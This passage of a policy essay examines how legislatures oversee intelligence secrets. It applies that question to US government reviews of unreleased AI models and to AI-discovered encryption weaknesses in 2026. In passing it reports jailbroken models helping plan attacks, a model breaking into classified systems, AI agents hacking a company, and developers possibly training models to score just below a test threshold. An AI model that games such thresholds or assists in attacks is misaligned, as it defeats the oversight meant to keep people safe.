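By then the Bundestag had a separate committee of inquiry into NSA surveillance, which sat from March 2014 until June 2017. It could summon witnesses and heard many of them in public, but the government withheld nearly all its files on the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *wer kontrolliert wen*, the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, says that the government obstructed the inquiry from the start and that opposition members went to court to try to make the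 committee summon Snowden.

The inquiry also wanted the list of NSA search terms. The government refused because Washington had not agreed, and appointed a retired judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the list and report on it. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in October 2016. A trusted expert might similarly examine AI training methods without showing them to legislators. The government should not choose the expert, though, or legislators will have reason to doubt the result, as the German opposition did.

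On 1 December 2016 WikiLeaks published 90 gigabytes of documents from the German inquiry into NSA spying. The collection held 2,420 documents submitted by government agencies, including 125 from the BND, according to IBTimes UK's *WikiLeaks releases 2,000 files from German inquiry into NSA spying scandal*. The Bundestag's speaker, Norbert Lammert, planned to let prosecutors investigate, according to *German Parliament chief to OK probe of WikiLeaks documents* (2016).

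Some people suspected that the Russian hackers who had broken into the Bundestag's network in 2015 had taken the files. Der Spiegel reported that unnamed security officials saw no sign of this and thought an insider was responsible. RT's *Berlin whistleblower behind German-NSA secret data leak, not Russian hackers* (2016) repeated the report, though RT is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in that conclusion. An insider could have been a legislator, a member of staff or an official. The parliamentary side is a natural suspect because the files were exhibits in the inquiry, but this doesn't prove that the leak came from there.

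The executive had a worse leak during the same inquiry. In 2014 police arrested a BND employee, Markus R., who had sold more than 200 documents to the CIA, reportedly including some about the inquiry. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2016.

### The Dutch party leaders

In the Netherlands, ministers brief a committee of party leaders from the lower house of parliament, nicknamed the *commissie-stiekem* (roughly, "sneaky committee"). The government does not choose the members, and they have enough political weight to threaten a minister's career. But they have little time for the subject and cannot share what they hear with their parties' intelligence specialists. A separate review body with access to the intelligence services' files checks whether the services have obeyed the law, and supplies some of the expertise the leaders lack.

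In October 2013 the Dutch interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, said on television that the NSA had collected data on 1.8 million Dutch phone calls. Dutch intelligence services had actually collected the data and shared it with the Americans. Ministers told the party leaders this in secret that December, but did not correct the statement publicly until February 2014. For several weeks opposition leaders knew that the minister had misinformed the public but could not say so.

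The newspaper NRC Handelsblad then reported what the committee had heard, and the committee asked prosecutors to investigate, which meant investigating some of the country's most powerful politicians. Prosecutors concluded in 2015 that they could not take the case further, because only the government or the lower house can order the prosecution of a member for an offence committed in office. The house set up its own inquiry under Carola Schouten, which reported in January 2016 that it had found too little evidence to prosecute anyone.

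The leak revealed something the public arguably had a right to know, but it also showed how hard it is to enforce secrecy among party leaders. They had a protection from prosecutors that an official suspected of the same leak would not have had.

### What each design gains and loses

| | Britain | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Prime minister nominates, Parliament appoints | Bundestag elects | Parties, by choosing their leaders |
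| Secrecy | No known serious leak | Large leak from the separate NSA inquiry | Leak in 2014, source unproven |
| Expertise | Own staff, but too few | Own staff, with a permanent commissioner since 2017 | Little time or staff, but a separate review body |
| Independence | Prime minister can block publication | Majority can exclude critics | Government has no say over membership |

Britain's better record on leaks may be partly due to vetted staff, criminal penalties and members who have time for the work, and partly to how little ministers let the committee see or publish. The German leak is weaker evidence about the control panel than about inquiries that collect thousands of documents and distribute them to many offices.

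A small committee with its own experts looks better suited to briefings on AI acceleration than party leaders, who would have to judge a technical report alone. Electing its members the way Germany does, and giving it the German panel's power to comment publicly, would make it more independent than Britain's committee. Party leaders would still need to know in an emergency, since they can get a law passed quickly.

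### Whether allies would share less

Governments often warn that allies will stop sharing secrets with a country whose parliament leaks. Intelligence services rely on what the British call the control principle, under which the service that supplied a secret decides who else may see it. In 2011 the British committee's chairman, Malcolm Rifkind, raised a similar worry about courts, calling the risk that they would reveal foreign intelligence "extremely concerning".

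The German government used this argument against the NSA inquiry. In May 2015 the BND's president, Gerhard Schindler, told the inquiry that partner services were reviewing their cooperation with his agency. The newspaper Bild reported that month that James Clapper, the American Director of National Intelligence, had ordered a similar review because of leaks from the inquiry.

There is less evidence that the allies carried out the threat. The clearest interruption came from Germany, where the BND stopped passing some internet data to the NSA in 2015 because the Americans would not justify their search terms, then resumed a few months later. No public break followed the much larger WikiLeaks publication of 2016. Allies could have quietly withheld some intelligence, including warnings, without outsiders knowing. But they had reasons to keep cooperating, including terrorism in Europe and the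 listening post at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, whose data the NSA wanted.

Schindler's warning was probably sincere, but Washington also wanted to avoid embarrassment over its spying in Germany. Threatening to share less was an easy way to discourage questions. The British committee's reports on detainees suggest that an ally can tolerate awkward scrutiny if it trusts the procedure. Grieve said the committee had removed just one word from more than 300 pages to meet an American security concern.

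The executive's conduct can damage trust too. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States, citing concerns about politicization in the American government rather than leaks from Congress.

If the American government passed a developer's figures on AI acceleration to Britain, as it passed on news of the encryption weaknesses in 2026, ministers could withhold them from the British committee until Washington consented. That exception would not cover figures the developer gave the AI Security Institute directly, because a company is not a foreign government. But developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily, so the company could respond by telling it less. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access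 models as another of the ten gaps it identified. With such powers, the institute would depend less on a developer's willingness to share, and ministers would have less reason to keep information from Parliament to protect that willingness.

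## The unpublished American framework for testing AI models, 2026

American developers also show their government unreleased models voluntarily. A White House framework has set the terms since August 2026. The White House explained it to selected companies but refused to publish it, and there appears to be no public record of any congressional committee seeing it. Legislators learned a good deal about unreleased models that year, mostly from the companies, but as far as is publicly known those briefings were about hacking and other misuse, not the pace of AI research.

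### The executive order of June 2026

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get it early.

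The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said in a social media post that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about which models would qualify.

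The order does not require anyone to tell Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it relies on existing appropriations, so officials did not have to ask congressional leaders for money, as Stimson did in 1944.

The reviews are a poor way to find out about AI acceleration, even for the executive. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the test measures hacking ability, not research speed, and officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. If a developer had a model available internally for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a 30-day review would start about five months into that period. To learn of a speed-up sooner, agencies have to talk to developers outside the reviews.

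### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export-control power to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a letter from five senators dated 3 August (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department did not disclose its security concern at the time, but it was reportedly a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

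The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talking to the administration. Developers deciding that summer whether to join voluntary reviews knew that the government could restrict access to a model that worried it.

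### A framework for companies only

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. The next day, staff went through the finished version with invited companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

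Some of the framework's contents became public anyway. According to Nolan, it covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and employees' use of it is limited. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that is right, a review could stop a company from using its best model in its own research for up to 30 days, which would directly slow any acceleration the model was causing. Legislators who have not read the framework cannot tell whether the executive has adopted such a restriction.

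The NSA wanted to go further than the order. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Two weeks later the government sent it 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", as Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

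The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, and the press reported it in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list of what the government withheld:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
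- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model

The office argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claimed protection for presidential communications and legal advice. The national security exemption covers only classified information, but in August the White House official had seemed to imply that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking loosely.

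Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. The only record the government identified was the draft executive order. This partly supports the group's complaint that the executive set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind", as Allen (2026) wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. But officials hardly need a statute to look at a model that a company offers to show them, though they would need one to stop its release.

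### The testing centre and the task force

Before the order, the government's main body for testing AI models was CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department that used to publish its evaluations. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, cited national security when he told CAISI to stop publishing them, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped.

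By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the President could bring it more attention and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned.

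The change also affects what Congress can find out. A committee can summon the head of a Commerce Department centre and examine its budget. But presidents of both parties have claimed that their close advisers do not have to testify at all, and an informal reporting line may leave few documents for Congress to request.

In the autumn Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force on what he calls "super intelligence". It left out CISA, the civilian agency that protects American computer networks, and experts warned that this could hamper its work with power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. The omission also matters for oversight, because the House Homeland Security Committee oversees CISA and no committee is on record as having had more briefings about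 unreleased models in the spring.

Clayton also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office in November, while Kirsten Davies awaits Senate confirmation as its director (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). He was then running the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the office that had refused to release the framework. He could argue that the task force's work is White House policy, not intelligence, and so falls outside his duty to inform the intelligence committees. The Senate's best opportunity to see the framework may be before the vote on Davies. Senators could ask for it then, much as Rockefeller's committee insisted in 2007 on seeing the surveillance authorizations before it would approve a bill.

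### Models that the government held back

Axios reported on 6 December, in an article mainly about encryption, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials keep it hidden.

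VandeHei does not name the models, and "several" may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models that the government restricted openly in June. The meaning of "rejected" is also unclear, since the order does not authorize a licensing requirement. Officials may simply have asked a developer to hold a model back, and the developer may have agreed, though after the order of 12 June it would not have been entirely free to refuse.

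VandeHei calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that only the NSA has the staff and skill to test the best models. The small budget of the Commerce Department's centre makes this plausible. However, being able to test a model doesn't qualify an agency to decide alone whether Americans may use it, because that decision affects competition, jobs and research as well as security.

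In Pozen's terms, the framework was a shallow secret, but until the article appeared the rejected models were a deep secret to most people outside the executive and the companies. The five senators seem to have suspected something of the kind, since they asked in their August letter about changes to models that officials had required of a developer "formally or informally".

The case for telling the intelligence committees is stronger here than when a developer reports its own progress. Slowing a model is the NSA's own action, and it could have a major impact on national security. The directive lists activities with such an impact among its examples of what is reportable. The NSA could still argue that testing a commercial product is cybersecurity work or regulation, not intelligence.

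### What reached legislators

Congress got some information from the developers themselves. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff.

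At a separate session that month, committee members watched jailbroken models help plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

In May, Anthropic executives showed the committee's members Mythos at work on software flaws, in one of the first live demonstrations of the model to Congress (Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). At about the same time, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him and Senator Tom Cotton about Mythos. This is the only briefing in the table from a security agency.

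| When (2026) | Who gave the information | Who received it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Hacking abilities of new models |
| May | Anthropic | House Homeland Security Committee members | Live demonstration of Mythos |
| By May | The NSA's director | Warner and Cotton | Mythos |
| September | METR's president | A Senate hearing, in public | An incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company |

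The briefings weaken one argument for disclosing only to the executive branch, which is that developers will volunteer less if they expect legislators to hear it. Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntarily talking to both branches, and the risk of leaks did not stop them from telling Congress about dangerous capabilities. They might be more reluctant to share training methods or evidence of how fast their research is moving.

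The weakness of this route is that the company decides what to show. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, and members asked about the dispute at the demonstration. A company in that position has good reason to impress legislators. A live demonstration also shows what a model can do on a prepared task, but not how the company uses the model internally.

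Outside experts could tell Congress only part of what they knew. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in September that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the incident and that the company tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Nondisclosure agreements let the investigators publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but restrict what they can say about the rest. These agreements would still bind them in a confidential committee session unless the company agreed to release them or the committee compelled them to testify.

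### Warner's disclosure

Warner first mentioned Rudd's briefing in May but gave no details. On 11 June he said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". No government agency has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

This was not a leak by Pozen's definition, because Warner spoke under his own name, as Torricelli had in 1995. It may still have been an unauthorized disclosure, depending on whether the remark was classified and whether Rudd had agreed to its release, neither of which is publicly known. A foreign intelligence service would have learned that American classified systems were vulnerable to a model like Mythos, but not which systems had failed or how. Knowing this might encourage it to build or steal such a model.

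The disclosure also worked as a limited check. Nine days earlier the White House had presented its reviews as a modest voluntary service, and Warner gave the public a reason to ask whether that was enough. But he was not exposing misconduct, and nobody could verify what he said. According to IBTimes UK, his claim covered nearly every classified system that Mythos was tested against, which may be far fewer than almost all government systems. Cotton, who attended the same briefing, could have helped clarify this, and so could Rudd at a public hearing.

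The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models the day after Warner spoke. There is no evidence that his remark prompted the order, and the department's reported reason was different.

Officials can argue against briefings by pointing out that one of only two legislators known to have heard the secret from the NSA repeated it within about a month. Supporters can answer that he kept the technical details to himself, and that voters needed to know how exposed their government was.

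### Whether any committee has seen the framework

Legislators may have read the framework in secret, but nobody has said so publicly. Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is among the most likely to have seen it. But he signed the letter of 3 August asking for the standards and procedures that a finished framework should contain, which suggests he had not seen it by then. The White House announced that the framework was complete the same day, so he may have seen it later. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were still asking in October how much the industry had influenced it.

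The refusal in Protect Democracy's lawsuit does not settle the matter for Congress. The Freedom of Information Act says it does not authorize withholding information from Congress, although executive branch lawyers read this as applying to committees, not individual members. A committee could ask for the seven pages and subpoena them if the White House refused. All five senators who signed the August letter were Democrats, and in the minority they could do little more than write letters. Democratic gains in the November midterms could give some of them more power in January 2027.

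### Delegated power and the case for secrecy

The five senators argued that when the executive uses "authority delegated from Congress", as it does with export controls, it must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures". This principle clearly applies to the order of 12 June. It seems not to apply to a voluntary review, because the government uses no delegated authority when a company offers to show it a model.

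The senators asked what legal authority officials relied on when they sought changes to a model whose developer faced export controls if it refused. If developers cooperate because they fear another order like the one Anthropic received, the voluntary reviews also depend on power that Congress delegated.

The administration could correctly reply that, legally, Congress can attach a reporting duty to any power it delegates, but senators cannot create one by letter. Still, legislators are badly placed to judge whether a power needs a reporting duty if they do not know how officials are using it.

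The letter also argued that unpredictable restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. It noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, but the worry is reasonable.

The administration has fairly good reasons not to publish the whole framework. A developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hackers could use a list of trusted partners to choose targets. But these reasons do not justify withholding the framework from a committee with cleared staff and secure rooms. The White House has already shown it to several companies, and letting the 21 senators on the intelligence committee read it seems unlikely to add much risk. The five senators had offered to receive anything sensitive in a classified annex. They asked for a reply within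 30 days, but none appears to be public.

Outside criticism came from both left and right. More than two dozen organizations asked the White House in September to release the framework, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had signatories including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, and was copied to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Adam Thierer of R Street called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller AI companies worried that customers would prefer models with the government's approval. These companies have a commercial interest in raising that concern, but they could not check whether the framework treated them fairly.

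### Pending bills and missing tools

Few of the bills before Congress would directly require anyone to tell legislators about unreleased models. The clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which provides for annual updates to Congress. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Ordinary committees could then question the agency's officials in public.

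The Congressional Research Service described two other proposals in July. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of some models before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, then a discussion draft, covered transparency and security testing. None of the four appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

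In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for technical standards and wider independent testing, including standards for how companies use advanced models internally. They proposed that CAISI lead the work. If CAISI resumed publishing test results, legislators could learn from them without a secret briefing.

Congress could also write a narrower rule requiring the NSA to tell the intelligence committees about every model it reviews, slows or rejects. Agencies usually have 14 days to report intelligence activities, which would fit within a 30-day review. The committees would then hear about a rejected model while they could still question the decision.

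Legislators would understand such reports better if they could use the technology. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the safety debate. By contrast, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Caution is sensible with tools that can read a senator's email and act on it, but a committee could try them on isolated computers in its secure rooms.

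## The encryption weaknesses reported to the National Security Agency in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers began telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The public learned of this on 2 December, and there appears to be no public record of whether anyone told Congress before then. Of the known episodes, this one is the most relevant to whether legislators should hear what developers tell security agencies about the pace of AI progress.

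### From the summer reports to the December warning

VandeHei names the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. He says they believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. He writes that the secret "held for months". If the first reports came sometime in the summer, the public warning followed ten weeks to five and a half months later.

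Anthropic and OpenAI described the discoveries a little differently in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two accounts are compatible, because a weakness can make a code much easier to break without making it easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has to try 2^128 possible keys, and a mathematical shortcut reduces this to 2^90. A machine that tries 10^18 keys a second would need about 11 trillion years without the shortcut and about 39 years with it. An attacker with 39 such machines would finish in about a year.

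While the reports were secret, security agencies publicly warned about related subjects. On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the United States and four close allies predicted that AI models would exceed the industry's expectations within months, not years (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). On 1 October the NSA (2026) announced new measures to protect national security systems against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and post-quantum cryptography is a newer kind designed to withstand one.

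The administration asked the developers to pause their cryptography research, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had paused at the NSA's request (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). One of the two said that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google's research nearly stopped in November.

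Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads like a polite objection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more content on a podcast broadcast the next day. He said the government had "correctly" claimed for itself the decision about who sees such work and when.

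News of the weaknesses came out over about a week. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

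### What is known about Congress

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to "the US government". The phrase could include Congress, but usually means the executive. VandeHei names only the NSA and the testing centre as recipients and does not mention legislators. It is not publicly known whether the Gang of Eight, the intelligence committees or any other members of Congress heard about the discoveries before December.

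Members of Congress may still have been told, because secret briefings leave few public traces and members who attend one usually can't talk about it. The NSA's director had told Senators Warner and Cotton about Mythos by May, and Anthropic says it regularly briefs congressional staff, so either the director or Anthropic could have told Congress about the weaknesses. But the companies consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and they may have agreed to let the executive branch handle informing Congress.

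Some people outside the government and the three developers knew before the public did. Eight technology companies backed the warning of 2 December after private briefings, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Five of them (Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle) were not among the developers that VandeHei names. "Yes, we were briefed on something," said Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. It was practical to include these companies because they run many of the systems that need new encryption. It would also be practical to include at least a few legislators, because Congress pays for replacing the government's own encryption.

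The law may also have required the NSA to tell the intelligence committees about its request to pause, which, like slowing a model, was the agency's own action. If Anthropic paused in October at the NSA's request, the agency made that request by 31 October. If the agency had also decided by then that the request was reportable, the usual 14 days for reporting it would have ended by 14 November, 18 days before the public warning. The NSA could argue that protecting networks is not an intelligence activity, or it could rely on the "due regard" exception, which covers the mathematics of an attack more convincingly than the existence of the request.

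### The case for secrecy

Officials had better reasons for secrecy here than in most of the earlier cases. A company can often fix a software flaw with an update in a few days, but a mathematical weakness remains until everyone using the affected method replaces it, which can take years and sometimes requires new hardware. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. A foreign intelligence service that learned how to exploit the weakness could use that knowledge on the messages it had already stored, and no later repair would protect them.

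Knowing that a weakness exists could help an adversary too, because mathematicians search harder when they are sure there is something to find. In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were conducting "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American developers. Distillation means training one model on another's output. The warning shows how much effort rivals put into catching up, although distillation would not directly expose an unpublished discovery. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a December Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state hackers.

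The risk of theft is a strong reason to limit who can see the research, but a weaker reason not to tell legislators that it exists. Hackers would look for the method on the developers' computers, and a senator could be told about the research without being given the method.

The government also needed time to prepare advice. If the news had leaked in August, banks and software companies would have known that they had a problem but not what to do about it. Even the planned announcement caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. One American official even told people that they did not have to hoard food. Anyone who knew beforehand could have made money by betting against bitcoin. That is a reason to tell few people, but it applies to officials and company employees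 as much as to legislators.

Supporters of executive-only disclosure can cite the months the news stayed private as evidence for excluding Congress only if officials did exclude it. If the intelligence committees knew all along, those months would be evidence that legislators can keep such a secret.

### What earlier notice could have changed

Legislators, who already knew that a switch to the new encryption was coming, could have paid for a faster one. In November 2024 Congress's auditor reported that the government still needed leadership to fully define its strategy for the quantum threat (GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024)). Some experts then expected a quantum computer capable of breaking certain encryption within 10 to 20 years. An order Trump signed in June 2026 gave agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. A legislator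 who knew only these dates would have had little reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses, moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Delay matters because an adversary can store encrypted messages and read them once it learns to break the encryption. Suppose a department's messages have to stay secret for ten years, the department replaces its encryption in 2030, and an adversary that has been storing its traffic breaks the old method in 2032. The adversary could then read messages sent between 2022 and 2030 that still have to be secret. If the department had switched in 2028, the messages sent after that would have been safe. Late notice to Congress can delay the switch, because agencies need funding before they can buy new equipment. But notice a few months earlier would not necessarily have brought the switch forward by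 a few months, since Congress is slow to approve money and agencies are slow to spend it.

Briefed members could have asked for the money without exposing the secret. The threat from quantum computers was real, public and sufficient to justify the spending, and the NSA used it to explain its measures in October. This would have somewhat resembled the 1944 appropriation for the atomic bomb, in which a few leaders knew more than the colleagues whose votes they wanted. However, members voting for new encryption would have known what they were buying and been unaware only of one reason for the hurry.

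Earlier notice would probably have made more difference to the pause, which was a policy choice with obvious drawbacks. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures apply to cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, argued that foreign companies would do the research themselves, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The NSA could reply that nobody can steal a discovery that American developers have not yet made. A committee that knew of the request could have asked what it was based on, when it would end and whether all three companies had complied.

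Legislators have another reason to ask questions because the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and a weakness is most useful to codebreakers while few people know about it. No public evidence shows that the NSA delayed its warning to exploit the weaknesses, and it warned earlier than the companies expected, which suggests that it did not. Still, the same agency received the findings, asked the companies to stop looking for more and, with other officials, decided when to tell the public. Outside the executive, few people other than an intelligence committee with cleared staff could check how the agency had balanced its two roles.

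The NSA is now considering stricter rules. According to Geo News, they would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit customers' use of AI to find weaknesses. They would be the tightest American restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the rules are meant to bind companies, Congress has a strong claim to debate them first, and it can do that properly only if some members know what the discoveries were and what the pause achieved.

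### Existence, implication and method

A briefing about a discovery could tell legislators that it exists, what it implies, and how it works. The events of 2026 show that officials can release this information in stages. In June the allied agencies urged organizations to prepare for more capable AI without revealing any particular discovery. On 2 December the NSA confirmed that there were discoveries and that some systems needed to be replaced sooner. Three days later the companies added that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

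Legislators did not need the method. Few could have followed the mathematics, and knowing the method would not have helped them set a budget or question the pause. The method was also the information that could do the most damage if it leaked.

Legislators needed to know that the discoveries existed, but that would not have been enough. The NSA did not say in its warning whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public, as Sabin noted in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, but for three days outsiders could not be sure whether the warning was about it. A legislator who knew only that AI had found a weakness might have assumed that it was, and hesitated to pay for the standards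 that were the remedy.

Legislators therefore most needed to know the implications, including which government systems were at risk, how soon an attack might become practical, what replacing the systems would cost and how confident the experts were. Some of this information comes close to revealing the method, because an attacker who learns which algorithm is affected knows where to look. The NSA dealt with this in its public guidance by telling operators to remove several methods that the government does not approve, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. A committee could similarly receive a list of systems to replace, with costs and dates, that did not single out the weak algorithms.

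Without the method, legislators would have had to rely on someone else's judgment of how serious the weaknesses were. They could have asked independent cryptographers with clearances to read the details and report back. Anthropic set a partial precedent when it showed its results on the post-quantum standards to a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. As in the German inquiry, the government should not choose the cryptographers who report to legislators.

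By 5 December the public knew that the discoveries existed and much of what they implied, and the companies and the government had agreed on what to release. It is hard to see why eight legislators could not have heard the same information in a secure room in October. The best argument for waiting is that the advice was not ready and an early leak would have caused alarm, but that risk has to be weighed against the value of letting someone outside the executive question the pause as it began.

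### How AI acceleration differs

The encryption weaknesses had a known remedy. The Commerce Department began publishing post-quantum standards in 2024, so the government could tell people what to do as soon as it told them about the problem. Nobody has a comparable remedy for AI research that is moving three times as fast as before, and legislators might disagree about whether it is a problem. They would need more time to consider it, so early notice is more valuable.

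The government also had to warn banks, software companies and government contractors about the weaknesses so that they could replace their own encryption. The executive could respond to AI acceleration without asking the public to do anything, for example by restricting a developer, buying computing power or putting a new model to military use. It could therefore keep the acceleration secret for much longer than it kept the encryption weaknesses secret.

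A single briefing could have covered most of what legislators needed to know about the weaknesses, with updates as agencies replaced their systems. The pace of AI research can change from month to month, so a July estimate of that pace may be misleading by December. But a leaked estimate would do much less harm than a leaked cryptographic method.

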